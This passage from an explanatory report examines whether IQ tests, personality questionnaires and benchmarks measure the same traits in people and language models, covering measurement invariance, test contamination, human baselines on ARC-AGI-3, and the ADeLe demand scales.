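In this example, machines get 30 points for something other than the trait, perhaps because they have seen some of the questions before. A person and a machine who both score 60 look equal, but the person has four times as much of the trait, if zero on the scale means none of it. A machine that scores 70 would appear to have more of the trait than the person, although its trait level is only 2.

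Because both loadings in the table are 10, a gain of 10 points means one more unit of the trait in either group. We could compare how fast people and machines improve, but not their levels. If machines followed 50 + 5 × trait, the same gain would mean two units for them, and both comparisons would fail. With a loading of zero, a machine's score wouldn't reflect the trait. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

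Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, says that researchers need equal loadings and equal intercepts (or their equivalent for answers on a rating scale) before they compare the average scores of people and language models. Under the stricter definition of measurement invariance that the psychometrician William Meredith gave in 1993, any two test-takers with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of getting each possible score, whichever group they belong to.

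Nobody can observe the trait, so researchers check invariance by using several tests at once. Suppose three tests have loadings of 10, 8 and 5 points for each unit of the trait. If one group has two more units of the trait than another, it should score 20, 16 and 10 points higher. If it scores 20, 16 and 40 points higher instead, the trait cannot explain all of the last gap, and the third test probably has an intercept 30 points higher in that group. The check would miss an outside advantage that raised the three scores in the proportion 10:8:5, because the effect would look exactly like a difference in the trait.

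### Rising scores across generations

Invariance can fail even between one generation and the next. In many countries, intelligence test scores rose through much of the twentieth century, typically by about 3 IQ points a decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. At that rate, the average person of 1930 would have an IQ of about 79 by the standards of 2000. Taken literally, this means that half of the adults of 1930 were less intelligent than about 92% of people seventy years later. That is hard to believe, because the adults of 1930 ran the factories and schools of their time.

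Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined whether the abilities the tests are meant to measure could explain the gains. They used new data on three Dutch tests, including the Wechsler adult test between 1967 and 1999, and reanalysed two earlier studies. In all five cases they found measurement invariance between generations "untenable". On some subtests, people with the same ability scored higher in one generation than in another, by the same amount at every level of ability (a uniform bias).

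In an example from Flynn, someone asked in 1900 what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. Schooling has since taught nearly everyone to sort things into abstract categories, so a person today can give that answer without being better at reasoning than someone in 1900.

Wicherts and colleagues showed that the rise in scores is not a clean measure of any change in intelligence, but they did not show that intelligence had stayed the same. They compared people from the same countries, a few decades apart. Language models differ from people far more than one generation of Dutch adults differs from the next. That doesn't prove that an IQ test works differently in language models, but it is a reason to check for invariance rather than assume it.

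### A short program with an average IQ

A simple program can get an ordinary IQ score. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project that did so with about 960 lines of code. The program looked for keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked whether the numbers rose by a fixed amount, by a fixed ratio or in one of a few other common patterns. For word puzzles, it searched a list of words. To find the two letters that complete WI and begin a word ending in NT, it could try each possibility until it found DE, which gives WIDE and DENT.

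| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. IQ Test | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| IQ Test Labs | 59 |

The program's average over all twelve tests was 96.27. Sanghi and Dowe helped it by retyping most of the questions in a form it could read. When it couldn't handle a question, such as one with pictures, they gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on average. It did best on tests full of mathematics and patterns and worst on those that required general knowledge or understanding language.

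Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, add that an undergraduate wrote the program in about a quarter of a semester. They were answering the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had challenged AI researchers to give their systems a real IQ test and doubted that anyone would soon accept. They agreed with him that IQ tests are a better guide to intelligence than chess or quiz shows. But nobody thought the program was intelligent, and its purpose was to show that conventional IQ tests don't suit machines.

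Detterman could have replied by choosing harder tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Their designers pick tasks that people can do and current machines can't, and replace them once machines catch up. IQ questions chosen this way would separate people from the machines of that year but would have no particular connection with intelligence.

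A score of 108 supports the claim that the program, with its questions retyped, did about as well on that test as a slightly above-average person. When a person scores 108, we can also expect them to be able to follow a conversation, learn a card game and find their way home. The program had none of these abilities, and IQ tests never check for them because almost everyone who takes the tests has them.

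### Why correlations among people may not carry over

An IQ test samples a few skills and relies on correlations to estimate the rest. Those correlations depend on how people acquire the skills. Most people learn words by working out their meaning from how others use them, so a large vocabulary is a sign of good reasoning. A program with a dictionary file can define more words than any person but cannot reason at all. Similarly, a person repeating a string of digits has to hold them in mind, but a language model can refer back to them because they are still in its input when it answers.

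Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it doesn't help to use only the tests that correlate best with general intelligence in people, because these aren't reliably the hardest for specialised machines. Machines do well at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading on the general factor, but the 2003 program also did well at completing series, which has a high one. Reading distorted letters takes people no thought, so it presumably has a very low loading, but most machines at the time couldn't do it.

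They also argue that machines have no natural population in which to calculate new correlations. Someone could write a program that fails every easy question and passes every hard one, so machines' results on a question cannot establish its difficulty. The "average machine" means little when any computable behaviour is possible. This argument is somewhat weaker now that researchers can test thousands of language models and have found strong correlations between their scores. But those models are built in similar ways from similar text, and researchers could not have inferred these correlations from the ones among people.

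### Language models on the Wechsler test

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on adapted parts of the Wechsler adult test. Clinical psychologists marked the answers and compared them with people's results. The study left out the subtests that require drawing or handling blocks, so the models got no score for processing speed.

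Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension, higher than 99.9% of people. Several models reached the maximum of 150 for working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture, Claude scored 81, and every other model scored lower than 99% of people.

In people, verbal and perceptual scores correlate. If the correlation is 0.6, about one person in a million would have a gap as large as the 64 points between Claude's two scores, in the same direction. A psychologist who met such a person would hesitate to report a single IQ, because an average of the two scores would describe neither ability. The verbal score supports the claim that Claude answered those questions better than almost anyone, but not the predictions psychologists make from a person's verbal score, such as how well they will do in a new job, because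 those predictions are based on data from people.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also built a harder set of tests and gave it to newer models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Its longest number sequences have 1,600 items, compared with nine in the Wechsler test. For the vocabulary test, they chose many rare words, which people find harder than common ones. The models scored about equally well on rare and common words. The order of difficulty may therefore differ between people and models, as it did between groups of prisoners in the parole data. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models would also score about equally well on both kinds of words if the test were too easy for them.

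### How human questionnaires fail

Most direct checks of invariance between people and language models have used questionnaires about personality and attitudes. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that nobody can assume a test validated on people is also valid for a language model. Later work has found specific ways in which such tests are not valid for language models.

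Personality questionnaires ask about the same trait in opposite directions. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this to separate a trait from a habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the question. On a scale from 1 to 5, they model the average answers as

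answer to a direct question = trait + bias

answer to a reversed question = 6 − trait + bias

The table shows four imaginary respondents. To get the final score, the marker flips the answer to the reversed item, so that 2 becomes 4, and averages the two answers.

| | Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Anxiety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
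| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Model that tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that tends to disagree | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between answers to direct and reversed questions will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who give high answers to direct questions will give low answers to reversed ones. If respondents differ mainly in bias, it will be positive. For questions about anxiety and related feelings, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 language models. The correlations for the other four traits they tested were also negative for people and positive for models. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

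Five of the models gave the same answer to all 300 questions. Commercial models, the most capable in the group, had less bias than the others but still more than the average person. On a questionnaire with only direct questions, the anxious person in the table and the model that tends to agree would both score 4. Such a questionnaire would also look reliable, because a model with a strong bias answers every question the same way.

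Sühr and colleagues estimated the loading of the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" on the trait of open-mindedness. In people the loading was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In GPT-4 it was 0.25, or about 6%. For GPT-4, they asked the model the same questions 100 times and treated each set of answers as a separate respondent. They admit that this is disputable, since the differences between runs come from randomness in how the model chooses words.

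Studies that look for the five personality traits in models' answers have a similar problem. In some results Lin describes, the factors mostly reflected whether a statement was direct or reversed. In others, a model agreed both that it was an introvert and that it was an extrovert.

A questionnaire could still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then setting them practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to black and white users. The models' answers stayed fairly consistent when the questions were reworded, but much less so when the order of the answer options was reversed. Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another as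 they do in people, but none of them predicted how the models behaved in the tasks. In some cases, models that scored as less sexist or racist behaved in a more biased way.

These results are weaker evidence about tests of ability, because a model can agree with any statement but can't produce a correct proof just by agreeing. The closest evidence on abilities is Ilić and Gignac's finding that abilities did not separate among models as they do among people, although their study used AI benchmarks rather than the tests psychologists give people.

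### The case for tests made for machines

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and develop tests for AI instead. They argue that the loadings and difficulties test-makers estimated from people may not hold for language models. The construct itself may also not apply, because psychologists arrived at traits like trust and anxiety by studying beings with bodies and social lives. The traits that matter most in language models might be ones people don't have.

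Sühr and colleagues argue that even comparisons between models can fail. The MMLU exam has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Training a model further on law will raise its overall score, but it would be absurd to say that this makes the model more generally intelligent. They accept that benchmarks are good for ranking models trained on the same data. Those rankings often stay the same when researchers build a fresh version of the test, even though the scores change. A person has not been trained on the same data as any model, so there is no such reason to expect a ranking of people and models on one task to hold on another.

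A new test would be hard to calibrate for language models. Psychologists calibrate a test on a representative sample of people, but it isn't clear what a representative sample of models would be. Thousands are available, many are variants of a few originals, and next year's may be very different. It also isn't settled whether one model counts as an individual or, because it can answer as many different personas, as a population.

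*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that using constructs made for AI is not enough to ensure that a test reflects behaviour. The questionnaire asked 25 models about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and produced five consistent factors. When 151 people rated what the models wrote, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' descriptions of themselves. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for caution, which the raters judged most consistently. The problem may be asking models about themselves, in which case a test that gives them tasks to perform could work better.

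If people and machines take different tests, as proposed, nobody can use the scores to say whether AI has reached human level. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted a universal test for people, animals and machines for this reason. But a simple learning program did about as well as university researchers on the seven exercises, which shows how hard such a test is to build. A buyer who can count mistakes directly, like the law firm described earlier, doesn't need a universal test.

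### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include a test's questions and answers. Evaluators call this contamination. Its effect is easy to describe with the equation for a score. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of the 100 questions on a test, and its ability is the share of unfamiliar questions that it can solve. Without memorisation, its expected score would be 100 × ability. With it, the score is

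40 + 60 × ability

Contamination has raised the intercept from 0 to 40 and cut the loading from 100 to 60. A model that can solve 50% of unfamiliar questions now scores 70 instead of 50, while one that can solve 90% scores 94 instead of 90. Memorised questions therefore raise weak models' scores most and narrow the gaps between models.

The usual remedy is to write new questions. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues created most of theirs by computer or from scratch, and Jung and colleagues reworded the statements in their questionnaires partly for this purpose. Rewording may not remove the whole advantage, because a model may have been trained on thousands of similar questions. Chollet would not count skill gained that way as intelligence.

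A model can also get right answers to questions it has never seen by using a clue the test's designer did not intend. The classic example of this problem is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements people made when it reached the right number.

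Tests of whether language models understand other people's beliefs have the same problem. In a typical story, one character doesn't see that something has changed, and the model must predict what that character will think. Lin cites a study in which GPT-4, now an old model, got 97.5% right on one version. When the researchers changed the story so that an object was on a box instead of in it, its accuracy fell to zero. A model that worked out what each character could see should have handled this change, so GPT-4 had probably relied on familiar wording.

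In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested whether AI models were using shortcuts to solve abstract puzzles. The puzzles were like those in Chollet's ARC tests, each built around a simple idea such as "inside" or "above". The models, which included OpenAI's o3, had to give both the answer and the rule they had used. When the puzzles came as text, with numbers standing for coloured squares, some models gave at least as many right answers as people. But their rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and frequently relied on surface features instead.

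For example, suppose the intended rule is to keep the shape at the top, and in every example the top shape also contains the largest number. A model that keeps the shape with the largest number will get full marks, but it would fail on a new puzzle in which the largest number is at the bottom.

The study shows that accuracy alone can overstate how well a model grasps an idea. However, the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer, and Contreras's results give some reason to distrust models' reports about themselves. A rule that differs from the designer's can also be just as good a solution, provided it works on every new puzzle the designer would accept as fair. Only puzzles on which the two rules give different answers can test whether it does.

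### Wrong answers from capable systems

Tests can also understate ability. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through a machine. He would have scored poorly on a conventional intelligence test because of how he had to answer.

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do on a given occasion. A tired speaker who muddles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often mistake a difference in performance for a difference in competence, because people and machines face different limits. Image-recognition programs, for instance, sometimes identify meaningless patterns as familiar objects,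 which people don't seem to do. But these programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that a picture only looks a bit like a bagel. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from labels too, people tended to pick the same label as the machine.

He suggested several ways to make comparisons fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision away from the centre of an image, or give people the machine's limits, as in the labelling experiment. They can also give each group a version of the task that suits it, as animal researchers do when they let a bird peck where a monkey would press.

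In 2024 the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two kinds of anthropocentric bias in judgements of language models. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. They give three other possible causes:

1. The test makes a side demand. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical requires it to understand the question as well as the grammar. It may do better if researchers simply check whether it treats the correct sentence as more probable than an incorrect one.
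2. The model lacks room to work. If it has to answer at once, it can't write out the intermediate steps that a person would do on paper.
3. Another process inside the model interferes with the one that would have given the right answer.

The other bias is to dismiss a model's success because the model didn't succeed the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf think that a different method can still amount to real competence. The word "shortcut" should therefore be used carefully, because it can mean either a trick that fails on the next question or just a method that people don't use.

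In the harder algebra test by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, the models' performance depended on the format. Each of the 39 problems presents balanced scales, and the test-taker must work out which shapes would balance the last one. The models got the problems either as text or as pictures, with the same underlying mathematics. Over successive generations, models came close to mastering the text version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack a general reasoning ability that works in any format. But the models may reason well and misread the pictures, in which case the picture version would test vision in machines and algebra in people.

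Beger and colleagues found evidence for an explanation of this second type. When they showed their puzzles as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply. But a substantial share of the rules the models produced still captured the intended idea, and the models often failed only in applying them. Accuracy alone would have understated how often the models found the intended idea in the images, although it had overstated this for text.

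### Excuses need their own tests

Defenders of AI can blame a test's format for any failure, and critics can blame memorisation or shortcuts for any success. If neither side has to supply evidence, no result could change anyone's mind. Sühr and colleagues, who want hypotheses that a test could refute, make a related complaint about personality tests. Researchers call a model's personality human-like when its scores resemble people's, and can say it has a different personality when they don't.

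An excuse meets that standard if it predicts what will happen when researchers remove the supposed obstacle. Suppose two models each solve 30% of the picture algebra problems. A researcher could give them the same problems in text form, and separately ask them to name the shapes in each picture, which requires vision but no algebra.

| | Picture algebra | Naming the shapes | Text algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
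| Model A | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| Model B | 30% | 98% | 35% |

Model A can do the algebra but often misreads the shapes, so its failures can be attributed to perception. Model B fails at reasoning, since it sees the shapes correctly and still can't solve the problems. When the problems are presented as text, the researcher has to make sure that the text doesn't give away part of the solution, for example by listing the scales in the easiest order for solving them. If the aim is to compare people with the models, people should get this easier version too.

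Even when there is a good reason not to count a failure against the ability being tested, the failure can still reveal a limitation that matters elsewhere. Model A is competent at algebra, but an engineer who needs someone to read diagrams would still be right not to use it.

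## Human baselines and scales shared by people and machines

Even if a test measures the same ability in people and machines, evaluators have to decide which people to compare a machine with. Those people's performance is the human baseline. It depends on who they are, how much time and help they get, how many attempts they have and what they earn for doing well.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

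Suppose ten people take a test, and each has a 40% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others. The average person scores 40%. If we count a problem as solved when at least one of the ten solves it, the group scores 99%. A machine that scores 70% is far above the average person and far below the group, so a journalist could use accurate scores to call it either superhuman or subhuman, depending on the baseline.

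*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of Chollet's ARC puzzles, and that between them they solved every puzzle. The human score on the harder ARC-AGI-2 is often given as 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means at least two people solved each task, at least in part. Its author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

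*VISTA* (2026) compares AI with people on three benchmarks, each with a different kind of human reference.

| Benchmark | People tested | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | Median number of actions among those who finished a level |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median score |
| BabyVision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Average accuracy, 92.3% on the questions used |

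Specialists can also serve as the human baseline. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the subject average about 70%, and models had passed 85% by 2025. Time limits also affect human scores. The reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study has 13 questions and a two-minute limit, so people can miss points on questions they never reach. METR's time horizons also use a human baseline, which is how long the tasks take skilled people who are new to the project.

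In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and found widespread problems. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty. Without that estimate, readers may not be able to tell whether a model has passed the human level. For example, if 16 people average 92% with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the population's average runs from about 87% to 97%, so a model that scores 95% may or may not be better than that average.

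Better reporting would fix some of these problems with little extra work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI one.

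### How ARC-AGI-3 measures people

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the better documented human baselines. It is a collection of small computer games without instructions, built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions the player needs, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

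*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes how the foundation tested people in San Francisco. Each person came for a 90-minute session and tried about nine games, with no instructions and a limit of 30 minutes per game. They could restart a level but had only one attempt at each game. They earned $115 to $140 for the session and $5 for every game they solved. The foundation excluded people who clicked through the games without trying.

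Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which would be true even if most people failed most of the games. If each person had a 30% chance of finishing any game, about 85% of the games would have at least two finishers. The designers could discard the rest and describe the remaining set as 100% solvable, although the average tester had finished only 34% of it. The real games are probably easier than in this example, since six or more people solved many of them.

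For each level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the upper-median finisher, who is third among four or five. If the baseline is h actions and an AI system takes a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that doesn't finish scores zero. Later levels count for more, and each game's score cannot exceed 100%.

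Suppose four of the ten people finish a level, in 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, and an AI system takes 40.

| Person used as the baseline | Actions | AI system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 20 | 25% |
| Second fastest | 24 | 36% |
| Upper median of those who finished | 30 | 56% |
| Median of all ten | Did not finish | Cannot be calculated |

ARC Prize originally used the second-fastest person as its human baseline and switched to the median on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky run should not set the standard. That is sensible, but the new baseline still excludes everyone who got stuck.

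A score of 100% is therefore well above an average person's score. Someone who finishes every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions scores 44%, and someone who gets stuck halfway through a game scores nothing for its later levels.

### Two scores for one model

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

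The lower scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The higher scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about an earlier version of the standard setup, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that the setup discarded the model's reasoning after each move, whereas OpenAI trains and sells its models with that reasoning retained. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. After GPT-6 Astra's release, The Next Web's *OpenAI's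 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the critical case in its headline. (A harness is the software around a model.)

The adapted setup seems better suited to comparing models with people, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. If they had forgotten everything after each move except what they had written in a notebook, they would probably have played worse, and nobody would have used their results as the human baseline. The standard setup is better for comparing one company's models with another's. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard setup also tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do.

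The 70.3% is also hard to interpret. A system that finished every level with 19% more actions than the baseline would score about 70%, and so would one that played 70% of the games perfectly and made no progress in the others. Either might do better than the average person tested, but we can't tell without knowing what those people scored under the same formula.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it learns these games with less trial and error than the median person who finishes them. But the formula counts only actions, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. People had at most half an hour per game and earned their bonus for finishing, however many actions they took, so they may reasonably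 have tried things out instead of thinking first. With no time limit and a bonus that depended on the number of actions, the human baseline would probably have been lower.

The machine also cost more per game than people did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for what should be 55 games, or about $340 a game. People cost $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that most of that money pays for a person's time, and that the electricity to run a brain would cost about 0.067 cents per game. The machine was about 27 times as expensive as a person if we count the $12.78, or about 500,000 times if we count only the brain's electricity.

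Practice is harder to match between people and machines than memory or money. ARC Prize keeps the scored games private and makes them deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of imitations. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their code for colours in its reasoning without being told it. The human players were also new to the games, but many had presumably played other video games. It isn't obvious how much of either kind of experience a fair comparison should allow.

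### Rating tasks by what they demand

A human baseline applies to only one benchmark, so researchers have to measure a new one whenever a harder benchmark replaces the old one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes scales that apply to any task, using a four-step method called ADeLe.

1. They wrote rules for rating tasks on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and its volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need for it. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high or above), with three example tasks for each level.
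2. GPT-4o applied the rules to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For example, a story in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
3. They gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
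4. They used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly.

For step 3, they had to keep a question's other demands from affecting the result. A model that fails a question requiring simple arithmetic and advanced chemistry may still be able to do the arithmetic. So they counted a question at level 3 of a scale only if none of its other ratings was above 3. This left 3,785 questions for knowledge of the natural sciences. The largest Llama model got 62% of them right, and its ability was 4.3. If the test had contained far more questions at level 5, the model's accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike a score on the Epoch index, a model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

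To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 cases, with three people on each. They agreed with one another fairly well (0.83 on an index where 0.7 is considered good), and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus slightly more closely (0.86). This shows that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the levels are evenly spaced.

The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities, so a low score could have several causes. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, on understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability.

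We can roughly predict whether a model will answer a question correctly by comparing its abilities with the question's demands. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability. For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using the ratings of questions that model had already answered. They compared these predictors with one that used average word meanings and one that was a fine-tuned language model. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

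| New questions come from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings lose the least accuracy on unfamiliar material, as we would hope of scales that describe something general. Training with them also took only about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the fine-tuned predictor. They work less well for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, the score fell from 0.853 to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Few of the questions were hard enough for o1, and models have improved a great deal since.

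### Is it a ratio scale?

Zhou and colleagues say their scales are ratio scales, so a task at level 6 demands twice as much as a task at level 3. They accept that the raters only put tasks in order, using whole numbers from 0 to 5, but they give three reasons for treating the levels as a ratio scale. First, zero has a natural meaning, because a task may make no demand of a given kind, and developers can reduce a machine's computing power to zero. Second, they chose the levels so that about a tenth as many people would be able to do tasks at each level as at the level below. Third, researchers often treat ordered categories as interval or ratio scales when there are at least five of them.

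The third reason is weak. More categories let a rater record finer distinctions, but a ranking with ten places is still a ranking.

The second reason is better, because shares of people can be counted. But even if the raters had judged rarity perfectly, where to put zero would still be a choice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that about one person in 10^(L−1) can do a task at level L. Romero and colleagues state this rule of thumb slightly differently, then replace it with a simpler formula. The three versions give different values for how much more demanding one task is than another. In the table, p is the share of people who succeed.

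| Rule for the level | Task that 10% can do | Task that 1% can do | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − log₁₀(p) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 − log₁₀(p) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| −log₁₀(p) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The differences between levels are the same under all three rules, so they support at most an interval scale of the logarithm of rarity. Even that depends on our choosing to take a logarithm, and IQ scores depend on a similar choice. If we measured difficulty by rarity itself, the second task would be ten times as hard as the first.

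Zhou and colleagues also explain doubling in terms of the log odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. They say the log odds halve when the level doubles. This doesn't fit the curves they use, on which the log odds fall by the same amount each time the level rises by one.

| Level | Success on a curve like theirs | Success if log odds halve with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 81% |
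| 4 | 50% | 68% |
| 8 | 2% | 59% |

On the halving rule, success would never fall to 50%, so the model would have no ability level at all.

The method's good predictions are evidence that it is useful, but they do not support the claim about units either. The predictor is a random forest, which only compares ratings with cutoff values, so it would make the same predictions if the levels were renumbered 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Units are also a practical problem for the strongest models. Their abilities on some scales are above 5, where there are no separate ratings, and the fitted curve there depends on an assumption that every model's success rate falls to zero by level 20.

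### Levels tied to the world's population

Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ADeLe, want to replace the rule of thumb with data about people. They define the level of a task as

level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a base. With B = 10, a task that everyone can do is at level 0, one that 1 person in 10 can do is at level 1, and one that 1 in 100 can do is at level 2. This scale has a true zero, at the point where everyone succeeds. Ratios of levels don't depend on the base either, since changing it multiplies every level by the same number, as when we convert metres to feet. As a measure of rarity it is a proper ratio scale. A level-4 task has twice the level of a level-2 task, which means that a hundredth as many people can do it. Calling it twice as demanding is a further step.

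Researchers collected questions, with human success rates, from two international school tests (PISA and TIMSS), a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR, the UK Biobank and a benchmark that 189 British and American residents had taken. They rated each question on the ADeLe scales and estimated what share of the world's population would answer it correctly. If the levels were spaced as intended, each step up would make success about ten times rarer, but the spacing on several scales was very different.

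| Scale | Fitted base | How many times rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 87,000 |
| As intended | 10 | 10,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 9 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5 |

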